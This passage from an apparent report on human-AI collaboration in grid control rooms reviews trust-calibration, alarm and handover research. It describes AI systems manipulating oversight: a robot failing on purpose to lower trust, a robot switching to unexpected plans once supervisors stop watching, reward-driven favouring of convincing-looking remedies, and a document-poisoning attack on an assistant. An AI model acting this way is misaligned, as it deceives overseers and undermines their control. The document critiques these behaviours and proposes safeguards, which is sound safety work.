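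In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023) present a method that lets designers add explicit requirements about trust. In their driving example, the vehicle must visit three junctions in order without trust falling below 2 on a seven-point scale. On arrival, there must be at least an even chance that trust is 6 or 7. They tested the method with 21 people in a driving simulator. Explicit requirements are easier to inspect than a preference encoded in a reward function. But these requirements call for high trust regardless of whether the vehicle is reliable enough to justify it. A control room would also need an upper limit on trust, tied to the AI's estimated reliability.

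### The robot that fails on purpose

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* describes the best-known version of such a controller, the trust-POMDP. A robot has to clear three plastic bottles, a fish can and a wine glass from a table, but the person watching can step in and move an object themselves.

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
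| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

The researchers used data from 222 people to model how trust changed and how it affected the decision to step in. They compared the trust-POMDP with a controller that ignored trust and reached for the glass first. The trust-POMDP started with the bottles, which people were willing to let the robot try, and left the glass until last. Among 201 online participants, people stepped in 54 per cent less often for the can and 31 per cent less often for the glass with the trust-POMDP. With a real robot and 20 participants, the reductions were 100 and 71 per cent. The human-robot team scored significantly higher with the trust-POMDP in both experiments.

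The robot never failed in those experiments, so every intervention was unnecessary and more reliance was always better. Trust was also only weakly linked to behaviour. A model of people's decisions fitted the data only slightly better when it included trust (log-likelihood −153.4, against −156.4 without it). Much of the benefit may come from starting with easy tasks, which a designer can arrange without estimating anyone's trust.

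The researchers then simulated a robot that would drop the glass nine times in ten. They allowed it to fail on purpose and cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3. The resulting policy began with the can, to test the person's trust. If the person stepped in, trust was probably low, and the robot went on to the glass. If the person did nothing, the robot first failed with the bottles on purpose. This lowered trust, so the person would probably stop the robot when it reached for the glass. This policy averaged −1.36 over 10,000 simulated runs, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust.

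The simulation clearly shows that maximum trust is the wrong goal. It leaves open whether deliberate failure is a good way to reduce trust, because the comparison did not include a robot that warned people about the glass. The robot arm could not speak, but an AI in a control room can display its record on a screen, such as "correct in 17 of 20 storms".

Deliberate failure is unacceptable in a live plant. The policy depends on harmless failures, such as dropping a sealed bottle, and a grid has few of those. A bad switching action can leave too little margin for the next fault, and even a bad proposal that the operator rejects takes minutes to review. Planted errors would also distort the trustworthiness estimate unless someone marked each one in the log. Once operators knew of the practice, they could not tell during a storm whether a strange proposal was a fault, a planted error or a remedy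 they had not thought of. The company can get the same benefit from simulator exercises in which operators know that some proposals will be wrong.

### Learning whose proposal to follow

In *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, Henrique and Santos (2025) use "trust" to mean following someone's opinion, and do not try to estimate an attitude. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that takes the details of a case, picks one of several options and uses the resulting reward to improve its next choice. Here the details include the opinions of the person and the AI. The algorithm estimates the best decision and marks each opinion that agrees with that decision as one to follow. For line 12, it might learn to favour the AI's remedy in ordinary weather and the operator's when three lines are out.

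One of their three algorithms, LinUCB, scores each option as

θᵀx + √(xᵀA⁻¹x).

Here x describes the case, θ contains learned weights, and A records how much the algorithm has learned about similar cases. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which makes the algorithm try options it has little data on.

Henrique and Santos replayed three existing sets of decisions and reported rewards 10 to 38 per cent higher. Judging by their tables, this range mostly comes from comparing the best algorithm with the AI alone.

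| Decisions | AI alone | Person with AI | Best algorithm | Worst algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed dating, medium agreement between people and AI | 2,373 | 2,175 | 3,270 | 1,356 |
| Risk that a released defendant breaks the terms, standard advice | 663,560 | 635,340 | 744,700 | 546,800 |
| Diagnosis from colonoscopy videos | 6,303 | 5,979 | 7,858 | 4,380 |

A different algorithm performed best on each dataset. In all three rows of the table, the worst algorithm did worse than the person with AI, so a company that chose badly could have been better off without the method. Repetition may also partly explain the colonoscopy result. The data contain 8,619 decisions about only 504 videos, so the algorithm could have learned to recognise some videos from details such as the AI's confidence.

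Nobody in the study saw the algorithm's advice, so it is unclear whether people would have followed it. The method also assumes that the reward is immediate and accurate, but engineers on a grid may need days to grade a remedy. The uncertainty bonus favours little-tried options, which is a problem because the least-tried remedies are those for severe storms. A grid company could run a bandit on past cases to find conditions in which operators or the AI do better, but should not let it experiment on the live grid.

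### When operator trust and the estimate disagree

High trust in a reliable AI and low trust in an unreliable one cause few problems. The table shows how the company could respond to each of the four combinations of trust and reliability.

| | Trustworthiness estimate high | Trustworthiness estimate low |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator trust high** | The AI may execute approved remedies. Operators keep practising without it. | The AI may only propose. Displays show its recent errors, and operators practise spotting wrong remedies. |
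| **Operator trust low** | The AI may execute approved remedies, but operators can turn this off. They see its record and hear why it chose each remedy. | The AI may only propose, or runs without showing its proposals. Engineers look for the fault. |

*Illustrative policy.*

There is a serious case for basing the AI's authority on how much operators trust it. Operators know things that the estimate omits, and they may notice a decline months before it shows up in the log. If they distrust an AI that has the authority to act, they may undo its work or watch it so closely that they neglect the rest of the grid. They also take the blame when something goes wrong.

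Trust is a poor measure of what the AI can do. In an experiment by Itoh and colleagues, people's trust fell when they disagreed with the machine, even though the machine was correct. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* mentions a small body of research in which people's trust and self-confidence influenced whether they switched automation on, while the automation's accuracy and the difficulty of the task did not. If the AI's authority depended on operators' trust, two operators on consecutive shifts could run the same AI at different levels of authority in identical weather.

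When operators ignore warnings, automatic action can have the lower expected loss, so low trust is not clearly a reason to give the AI less authority. Inagaki (1995), in *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, included distrust of warnings in a probabilistic analysis and concluded that it is unwise to always insist on human control. But a company that gives the AI more authority because operators distrust it may be overriding people who are right to doubt it.

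The estimate should therefore set the upper limit on authority, and operator trust should guide displays, training and staffing. If trust is too high, the company might schedule a second person to check remedies. An operator can always choose a level below the limit. That is an explicit decision by someone who may have relevant knowledge, unlike a reduction that software makes because it infers distrust from a slow response.

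The estimate can be wrong too, so the limit should use its cautious lower bound. A comparison of success rates can also misjudge people's reasons for relying on a machine. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* presents a framework that detects over-trust and under-trust by comparing what the person and the machine can do. Its discussion of limitations concedes that people may also want faster work or a lighter load, and suggests multiplying the person's chance of success by a coefficient. Suppose an operator would get 90 remedies in 100 right and the AI 85. Leaving the job to the AI looks like over-trust. With a coefficient of 0.9 for an operator who has other alarms to handle, the operator's figure becomes 81, and relying on the AI looks sensible. (These figures are illustrative.)

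### A rule for raising and lowering authority

The grid company starts with the AI switching only after approval (level 5). The rule below covers promotion to level 6, where the AI switches unless the operator vetoes the action. It applies separately to ordinary weather and to storms. (All its numbers are illustrative.)

**Raise to level 6 only if all of these are true:**

- The 5 per cent lower bound on the AI's success rate in these conditions is above 0.95, using cases from the current software version.
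- The remedy is on a list that engineers approved in advance, and the operator can undo it before harm spreads.
- Every monitor has worked without a fault for 30 days.
- A quarterly review, with operators present, agrees.

**Return to level 5 at once if any of these happens:**

- A monitor reports a fault or stops sending its signal.
- Forecast wind rises above 70 km/h, or the grid enters a state outside the tested range.
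- An executed remedy leaves the grid unsafe.
- Two of the last 30 remedies in these conditions were wrong.
- The lower bound drops below 0.93.
- The operator on duty asks for it.

If the AI is partway through a remedy, it first finishes or reverses the sequence, whichever engineers have established as safe at that step.

In ordinary weather the lower bound is 0.974, so the AI can qualify for level 6. In storms it is 0.671, so the AI stays at level 5. Because it made three errors in 20 storm cases, the AI would need another 132 without an error to raise the bound above 0.95, which would take more than six years at 20 cases a year. After a software update, the AI would need 58 correct remedies with none wrong to qualify again, or 92 cases if one was wrong.

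The limit of 0.95 should come from the cost comparison. It would make sense if automatic execution saved 5 units per case and each wrong remedy that a review would have caught cost 100 units, because at an error rate of 5 per cent the average cost of these errors per case would equal the saving.

The lower bound alone responds too slowly to protect the grid. Suppose 3 of the next 30 ordinary remedies are wrong, about nine times the expected number. The lower bound for the new record of 206 out of 210 is still 0.957, because the long run of earlier successes outweighs the recent errors. The separate check on the last 30 cases catches the decline. A set of 30 cases has about an 82 per cent chance of containing at least two errors if the AI's true success rate has fallen to 0.90, and about a 4 per cent chance if it is still 0.989. The company should accept some needless demotions, since the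 operators would only have to approve remedies for a while, but a late demotion could lead to a blackout.

The gap between 0.95 and 0.93 prevents one result from moving the AI up and down repeatedly. Wind needs a gap too, so an AI that loses level 6 at 70 km/h should regain it only after the forecast has stayed below 55 km/h for two hours. Otherwise, gusts around 70 km/h could change the AI's authority several times in an hour, and the operator might approve one remedy and then wait for an approval request that never comes. The AI can regain its level automatically after wind or a brief data fault, but it needs a new review after wrong remedies.

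The rule is deliberately simple, because an operator should be able to work out the AI's current authority from the weather, the monitor lights and a short list on the wall. Inagaki warns that a complicated algorithm can cause "automation surprises" by responding to a condition slightly different from the one the operator has in mind.

### Objections to steering trust

Software that estimates trust can also manipulate it, even without planned failures. *Trust-Aware Planning* describes a robot whose supervisor can watch it or do other work. When trust is low, the robot follows the plans its supervisor expects, even though they take more effort. Once trust is high and the supervisor watches less, it switches to plans that take less effort but would have looked wrong. In an experiment with 79 participants, this policy took significantly less total effort than always following the expected plan,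 counting both the robot's work and the time people spent watching.

For line 12, a similar AI would propose familiar remedies until operators stopped checking, and then start using unfamiliar ones. The researchers' method assumes that the robot's model of the task is correct, and they warn that a robot unsure of its model should not build complete trust. A grid model is never entirely correct, so by that standard a control-room AI should not use this policy.

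An AI can learn the same habit without anyone intending it. If developers reward it for accepted proposals, it will tend to favour remedies that look convincing, which are not always the safest. The company should therefore train and grade the AI on what happens to the grid, keep trust ratings and acceptance rates out of its reward, and continue the blind grading from the parallel run. People can still use trust measurements to improve a display if they also test whether operators reject more wrong remedies afterwards.

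Giving the AI more authority also removes evidence about the operators. If it handles every ordinary overload, the company no longer learns how well its operators would have done, and the cost comparison goes out of date. The company could leave one in ten ordinary overloads to the operators, chosen at random from those that give them enough time to respond. With 180 ordinary overloads a year, that gives only 18 cases a year. Even if the operators handled all 18 correctly, the lower bound on their success rate would be about 0.85, so simulator tests would have to supply the rest of the evidence.

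*Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019) tests a way of dividing control that keeps people practising. The software takes no account of trust or the person's goal. In a simulated moon landing craft, it took over only when the craft was in danger. Otherwise it passed on the person's commands or blocked those that worked against safety. The 20 participants completed significantly more manoeuvres with this help, and the results suggest that their own skill improved too. However, the craft could hover safely while the person thought, and a power grid with an overloaded line has no equivalent way to wait safely.

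Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a broader objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They argue that matching trust to trustworthiness works only for "small-world" problems, where people know the options, the possible outcomes and what counts as correct. In "large-world" problems, some of these are unknown or change along the way. In their example, a hiker asks an AI which path is shorter. The AI answers correctly, but the path has no shelter, and the hiker slips in a storm and is hurt. The hiker was justified in trusting the AI, yet might have done better to wait or turn back.

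Benk and Sokol distinguish the choice itself from two higher-level questions: which strategy to use and what the decision is about. On line 12, the choice is which switch to open. The strategy might be to follow the AI, use a standing procedure or call the neighbouring grid company. The highest-level question is whether the aim is still to protect the line or keeping a hospital supplied now matters more. They want people and AI to work through uncertainty at all three levels, instead of reducing the interaction to whether a person accepts a recommendation.

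Benk and Sokol do not dismiss trust as irrelevant, and they accept calibration for well-defined problems. An ordinary overload is close to a well-defined problem because the line has a rating, engineers have listed the remedies and a simulator can grade the result. The promotion rule applies only to these overloads. The objection is much stronger in a storm that has already disconnected several lines, when a success rate from past overloads is of little help in deciding which customers to protect. Benk and Sokol offer no tested design for such cases, but the company can act on their point by letting the operator suspend automatic switching with one button when relieving the overload is no longer the right goal.

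## When the AI should call the operator and how control is handed over

An AI with authority to act on its own will still meet cases it cannot solve, and the rule for lowering its authority returns control to the operator when a storm arrives or a monitor fails. If the AI calls about every doubtful line, the operator will have little attention left for the call that matters, but if it waits until failure is certain, the operator will have no time to act. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, describe the same problem for people who supervise robots. The operator can also miss a call among other alarms. In a control-room experiment, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) found that a flood of alarms made it hard for participants to recover the plant and to concentrate on the AI's recommendation.

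### RTE's alarm competition

RTE, the French transmission company, launched a series of competitions in 2019 in which software agents run a simulated grid. For the 2021 edition, described in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), RTE and its research partners also asked agents to raise an alarm when they had low confidence in their own actions. The alarm had to name which of three areas was in trouble. Each agent ran the grid through 24 one-week scenarios in five-minute steps, while a simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day. Alarms made up 30 per cent of the final score and the cost of running the grid 70 per cent.

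The organisers modelled the operator's attention as a budget. Each alarm uses 1 unit, and the budget regains 1.5 units a day when there are no alarms, up to a maximum of 3. An agent with a full budget can therefore raise three alarms in a row, but must then wait about 16 hours before raising another.

An alarm counts only if it comes between 60 and 10 minutes before a blackout. Any later, and an operator could not study the problem. Any earlier, and the alarm is too vague. For an alarm t minutes before the blackout, the published score is

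100 × (1 − |35 − t| / 25) × area factor,

where the area factor is 1 for the right area and 0.67 for a wrong one. A scenario without a blackout earns 100, and a blackout without a valid alarm costs 200. (The scores listed in the paper fit a version that squares the fraction, which is more lenient towards small timing errors.)

| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios completed without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
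| Blackouts preceded by a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Share of time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

The winner searched sequences of up to four actions and raised an alarm only if it found none that would relieve the overload. The runner-up combined fixed rules with a learned model of when an alarm was appropriate.

Both agents were poor at locating trouble. Judging by the listed scores, eight of the nine valid alarms named the wrong area, although a random guess would be right one time in three. Some of the good timing was also luck. In two scenarios, both agents sent their last alarm at about the right time, but probably only because they had no budget left to send another. In six of the seven blackouts without a valid alarm, the alarm came only ten minutes before the collapse, often just after the opponent had disconnected an important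 line. Marot and colleagues concluded that the agents were not yet trustworthy enough.

A further test paired a simple alarm rule with two agents. The rule gave a successful warning in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios with an agent that never acted, but in only 10 with an agent that searched for remedies. Adding a check on what would happen if another line failed raised these figures to 21 and 13. A capable agent solves the easy problems itself, so its remaining failures are harder to foresee. A grid company therefore has to retest the alarm whenever it improves the part of the AI that chooses remedies.

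No human responded to these alarms, so the competition measured whether agents could predict their own failures but not whether operators could have prevented them.

Marot (2022) later argued that operators would not trust a purely autonomous agent that was still far from perfect, and that the aim should be an assistant that gives them control. The 2022 and 2023 competitions used grids with much more wind and solar power. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) reports that the team that came third in 2021 won in 2022 with an improved agent, which searches ahead through possible actions and can spot critical situations early. The 2023 winner trained its agent partly on actions that limit the damage if another line fails. Artelys, which came second that year, describes the task in its *White paper L2RPN 2023* (2024) as clearing congestion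 before it leads to a blackout. Agents have improved since 2021, so the figures from that year are a poor guide to how well a current agent would predict its own failures.

### How asking for help affects trust

*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) studied a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. In each trial, the robot either asked its human supervisor to steer the arm with a joystick or tried alone, in which case the supervisor could step in. The robot succeeded in 97 per cent of easy trials and 75 per cent of hard ones, in which an obstacle blocked the direct path. The robot and supervisor, as a team, scored 3 points if the robot succeeded alone, 1 if it asked for help, 0 if the supervisor stepped in and −4 if the robot failed.

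The researchers modelled the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the robot observed whether the supervisor stepped in and used this to infer whether the supervisor's trust was high or low. In the first round of trials, the robot asked for help at random, and the researchers used data from 33 students to estimate the model's probabilities. In hard trials, supervisors let the robot continue 94 per cent of the time when their trust was high and 43 per cent when it was low.

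A success in a hard trial turned low trust into high trust with a probability of 0.64, compared with 0.13 for a request for help. The researchers take the second figure as a sign that asking can repair trust, but its reported uncertainty is 0.17, so the true effect could be zero. There is better evidence that asking does little harm, because high trust almost always stayed high after a request in a hard trial.

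The resulting policy never asks in easy trials. In hard trials, it asks unless the probability that trust is high exceeds about 0.73. A calculation for a single trial gives nearly the same threshold. If the supervisor does not step in, a hard attempt scores 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 on average. Allowing for supervisors who do step in, the average is 0.94 × 1.25 = 1.175 with high trust and 0.43 × 1.25 = 0.538 with low trust. Asking always scores 1. If b is the probability of high trust, trying alone is better when

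1.175b + 0.538(1 − b) > 1,

which means b > 0.73.

In the second round, 18 new participants worked with this policy and with one that ignored trust and never asked. The median score was 84 with this policy and 69 with the other. The comparison did not include a robot that asks in every hard trial. By the researchers' estimates, such a robot would score about 76 on average, so roughly half of the 15-point gain might be available without estimating anyone's trust.

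The policy would also be dangerous in a control room. The robot succeeds in 75 per cent of hard trials regardless of how much the supervisor trusts it, yet it tries alone when the supervisor is least likely to stop it. The line 12 AI should decide whether to call the operator based on its chance of success and the time left, and it should never skip a call because the operator trusts it.

In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) had 11 people supervise the robot while also following a moving ball with a cursor. In the fitted model, 92 per cent of trust, on a scale from 0 to 10, carries over to the next trial. A request in a hard trial then adds 0.52, a success adds 0.78, a failure subtracts 0.43 and an interruption by the supervisor subtracts 0.12. The researchers again conclude that asking for help can increase trust. In their model, though,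 a request in a hard trial raises trust only if trust is below 6.5, and the average rating after such requests was already about 7.

Requests for help also let participants finish following the ball, because the robot stood still until they took over. Line 12, by contrast, would keep heating up while the operator finished a phone call.

### Calling when the operator can help

Jiang and colleagues trained a robot to decide when to call an operator based on its chances of making progress alone and the likely value of help. Twenty people supervised a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor site while they checked photographs of objects it had found. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions. In one, the robot never called. In another, it called when it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had found no new ground for 10 seconds. In the third, it used the learned policy. Under that policy,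 it called mostly when it was unlikely to make progress alone, and more often when a person was likely to help.

| | No calls | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Calls that led to help and then progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust rating | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

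The differences in trust were not statistically significant, so better-timed calls can improve the work without making people trust the robot more. The numbers will not carry over to a grid, because most participants were novices and a stationary robot does no harm, but the principle should still apply. If the operator has neither the time nor the information to improve on the AI's choice, a call wastes the operator's attention, and the system should start a prepared fallback.

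### The handover procedure

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a handover communicate the current state, the hazard, the task under way, the system's limits, the available actions and the time left. For line 12, the procedure could run as follows:

1. **Warn.** One call replaces the separate alarms from the same overload. It has its own sound and gives a deadline, such as "Line 12: decide by 17:05:30".
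2. **Show the state of the grid and the AI's intent.** The screen shows the measured flows and their age, what the AI has already switched, what it will do next if nobody intervenes, and which options remain.
3. **Confirm who has control.** The operator presses "take control", the software blocks further commands from the AI, and every desk displays the operator's name. Until then control stays where it was, so two parties never switch at once and neither assumes that the other is acting.
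4. **Hold a safe state if nobody answers.** The system calls a second operator and then starts a fallback that engineers approved in advance.
5. **Log the transfer.** The record includes who or what had control, when that changed, what the screen showed and whether the new controller confirmed.

The fourth step needs the most preparation. A robot that is balancing or carrying a load cannot safely stop, and an overloaded line remains unsafe if the AI stops switching. The fallback for line 12 could be a conventional automatic scheme that cuts wind generation in the north. This wastes electricity, but engineers can test the scheme without relying on the AI's judgement.

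Before the AI takes back control, the problem that led it to call the operator must be gone, and someone must renew its authority. The company should also limit automatic recovery attempts, because each failed attempt uses up time and wears the equipment.

### A ten-minute time budget

Suppose a parallel line fails at 17:00 and line 12 must be back within its rating by 17:10. (All times are illustrative.)

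| Step | Time needed | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| The AI detects the overload and prepares options | 10 s | 17:00:10 |
| A separate power-flow calculation checks the options | 20 s | 17:00:30 |
| The operator notices and acknowledges the call | 60 s | 17:01:30 |
| The operator reads the state and the options | 90 s | 17:03:00 |
| The operator compares the options and decides | 150 s | 17:05:30 |
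| The operator confirms control and sends the commands | 30 s | 17:06:00 |
| The switching takes effect | 180 s | 17:09:00 |
| The operator checks that the flow has fallen | 30 s | 17:09:30 |

The plan leaves only 30 seconds to spare. A faster AI would barely help, because the assistant in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) already produced recommendations in less than three seconds. The operator in this plan needs five minutes to respond, read and decide, so a clearer display or fewer options would save more time.

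The operator must decide by the time the fallback has to start. If cutting wind generation takes three and a half minutes and the check takes 30 seconds, the scheme must start by 17:05:30 to keep the same margin. If nobody has acknowledged the call by 17:01:30, a second operator has four minutes left to decide, which is too little time for a full review. The screen should then offer a simpler choice between one pre-approved remedy and the fallback.

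RTE's competition gave no credit for an alarm in the last ten minutes because that left no time for a study. During a ten-minute overload, an operator still has time to choose between options if they were prepared in advance.

The company should measure these times in the simulator, with other alarms on the screen, and plan for slow cases. If five minutes is only the average, many handovers will take longer and miss the deadline. Operators who have lost practice or have not been following the situation will also need longer.

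### Nominal and effective control

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, an August survey of advanced general-purpose AI in critical infrastructure, that nominal authority may not give people effective control during an incident. Operators have nominal control if the rules and software allow a veto, but they have effective control only if they can understand what is happening and change the outcome in time.

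Thapa and colleagues give four causes of the gap. Operators may rely too much on the AI's output. The AI may pursue its stated objective in a way that operators did not intend. It may behave well in training but pursue a different goal in unfamiliar conditions. It may also act faster than people can check. Their sources show that researchers have discussed these mechanisms, but not how often the mechanisms cause incidents.

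In one hypothetical example, an attacker tampers with a document that a grid company's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that appears to follow procedure, and a tired operator accepts it. Other software then reuses the same false information. The attacker largely determines the result, even though the operator has the final decision throughout. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* gives some reason to take this example seriously, because it found that participants with AI support looked more at the AI's suggestions than at the written procedure. They also faced fewer alarms, so the support had benefits.

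A company can use a simulator to test whether operators have effective control over the AI. Suppose the AI starts a wrong remedy in each of 50 exercises, and operators stop it before the switching takes effect in 31. They can nominally veto every action, but they have effective control in 62 per cent of these cases. If the veto came too late in most of the other 19 exercises, the operators need more time. If they never saw the mistake, more time would help only if the display also showed them what was wrong.

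Thapa and colleagues propose a similar test for the whole response. A company should measure the time from the start of unsafe behaviour until someone confirms that it is contained, instead of how fast software detects a problem. They also recommend "bounded deployment", which gives the AI limited permissions, keeps advice separate from the power to act, and provides a way to reverse its actions.

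### Machine speed, cyberattacks and cascading failures

At machine speed, a handover can fail even if everyone follows the procedure. An AI that sends five switching commands in two seconds has finished before an operator can read the first. The company can add a pause after each step that significantly changes the power flows, if the grid is safe during the pause. Otherwise, people have to approve the whole sequence and the conditions for using it beforehand.

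During a cyberattack, the information the operator receives at handover may be false. If an attacker controls the data feed, the screen can show line 12 at 80 per cent of its rating while it is overheating. The software should first block the AI's commands, using a switch that does not depend on the AI. Operators then need readings from a separate source, such as staff at the substation. Engineers should isolate the AI, preserve its logs and the documents it used, and contact the supplier. Restarting the AI and returning control because it appears to be working would repeat the mistake made with FirstEnergy's alarm servers in 2003.

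An attacker can also use up the operator's attention by provoking false alarms. Under the rules of RTE's competition, three false alarms would stop the agent from calling the operator for about 16 hours. A real control room can use an attention budget to group or delay minor calls, but the budget must never block an urgent one.

In a cascade, each failed line shifts its power onto others, which may then overload too, so a remedy that was correct a minute ago may now be harmful. The AI should drop any plan it calculated before the latest failure unless a new power-flow calculation confirms it, and the screen should show the operator that the old options have expired. Thapa and colleagues warn that AI protective systems may also react to one another and amplify a disturbance, and that companies using the same model could share the same fault. They acknowledge that evidence on such cascades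 is sparse.

Automatic protection should act alone when damage would occur before a person could respond. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* leaves rapid physical hazards to local protection, which must keep working if the AI, the network or central monitoring fails. On a grid, this protection is a substation device that disconnects a line when its own measurements cross a fixed limit. Neither the AI nor a routine handover should be able to disable it.

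A device that disconnects an overloaded line protects that line but may endanger the rest of the grid, because the power has to flow somewhere else. The AI and the operator should therefore try to relieve the overload before the device acts. If it does act, the AI should begin its next call to the operator by saying what the device disconnected, because every option prepared earlier assumed that the line was still in service.

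## When operators trust the AI too much

Approval steps, vetoes and handovers protect the grid only if operators notice when the AI is wrong. An operator who trusts the AI too much may not check its output, or may see a problem and explain it away. The term "over-trust" often covers four problems that experiments and accident reports show to be distinct, and these problems need different remedies.

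### Complacency, automation bias and two kinds of loss

Complacency means checking automation less than its reliability warrants. An operator has become complacent if they used to open the power-flow display before every approval but no longer do after a year of good results.

Automation bias means relying on the AI's output instead of looking more fully at the evidence. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice, for example by approving a remedy that overloads a second line. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the AI did not flag it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, suggest that some people who follow wrong advice never look at the readings that contradict it, some see those readings and discount them, and some look without taking them in. A better display mainly helps the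 people who never looked.

An operator who loses situation awareness no longer knows the current state of the grid, such as which lines are out and where there is spare capacity. Operators lose skill more slowly. After years of reviewing the AI's remedies, they can no longer find a good one unaided. Both losses can affect even operators who doubt the AI, because they don't get practice by distrusting it.

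### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why these problems get worse as automation improves. Designers who see operators as unreliable automate whatever they can. They leave operators to do the tasks that they could not automate, which are often the hardest, and to monitor the rest. Automation then removes what operators need to do either job.

Manual skills fade without use. Experienced process operators bring a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while beginners overshoot and correct. A former expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore handle the plant like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something is wrong, which demands more skill than usual.

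Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people recall best what they use often. They also need feedback on whether their ideas worked, which classroom teaching cannot supply. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who has ten minutes to relieve line 12 doesn't have time to do this.

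Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. Alarms therefore have to detect problems, but then someone must notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write a log does not solve this, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look broadly acceptable.

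Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If the AI reroutes power every time line 12 heats up, operators may not notice the month-by-month rise in flows from the north until no remedy is left. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

The paper is an argument supported by scattered studies, and it gives no figure for how quickly skill fades. Budzyń and colleagues published one from medicine in 2025, after studying four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before the AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres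 may explain part of the fall.

### Experiments with monitoring and decision aids

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published two experiments in which 40 people used a simple flight simulation. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation watched the engine gauges, and they had to catch any fault it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability caught about a third of the faults the automation missed, compared with about four fifths in the other group. When watching the gauges was the only task, people did well with either kind of automation.

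Participants in this experiment therefore became complacent only when they had other work to do. A grid company that tests its operators with only one alarm on the screen would probably overestimate how well they check the AI on a busy evening.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested both errors of automation bias in 1999, with 80 students in a simulated cockpit. Half had an aid that monitored the systems and recommended actions, and was usually but not always right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without one. When its recommendation was wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges showed it was wrong and the students knew the gauges were reliable.

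Manzey and colleagues used a task closer to control-room work, a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An aid diagnosed faults, and participants could verify a diagnosis by opening two to four readings. In earlier studies with this kind of task, between 21 and 75 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked it fully, and only a minority of those who had checked everything still followed it. For line 12, this suggests that getting operators to open the power-flow display matters more than persuading them to believe it.

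Professional pilots are vulnerable too. Manzey and colleagues describe a simulator study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel the aircraft behaving differently from what the aid implied. The aid that recommended an action did more harm.

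This difference is part of a wider pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. More automation went with better routine performance (average rank correlation 0.51), but also with worse manual performance after the automation failed (−0.34) and poorer situation awareness (−0.29). The harm seemed most likely when a system moved from analysing information to selecting actions. On line 12, that is the step from diagnosing the overload to choosing the remedy.

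Some individual experiments found no such harm. In one that Manzey and colleagues describe, participants whose aid acted unless they vetoed it spent longer checking its diagnoses than those whose aid only advised. The two groups were under different time pressure, so the result is hard to interpret. The meta-analysis is a good reason for the grid company to test operators most carefully where the AI chooses the remedy, but the company cannot use it to predict how many wrong remedies operators will miss.

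### Experts with AI advice

Recent experiments have mostly tested doctors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The researchers wrote a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

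| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists were misled less often, but even the very experienced ones got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was incorrect. The AI's suggestions were correct at first, like those of a new control-room tool that performs well in its first calm months.

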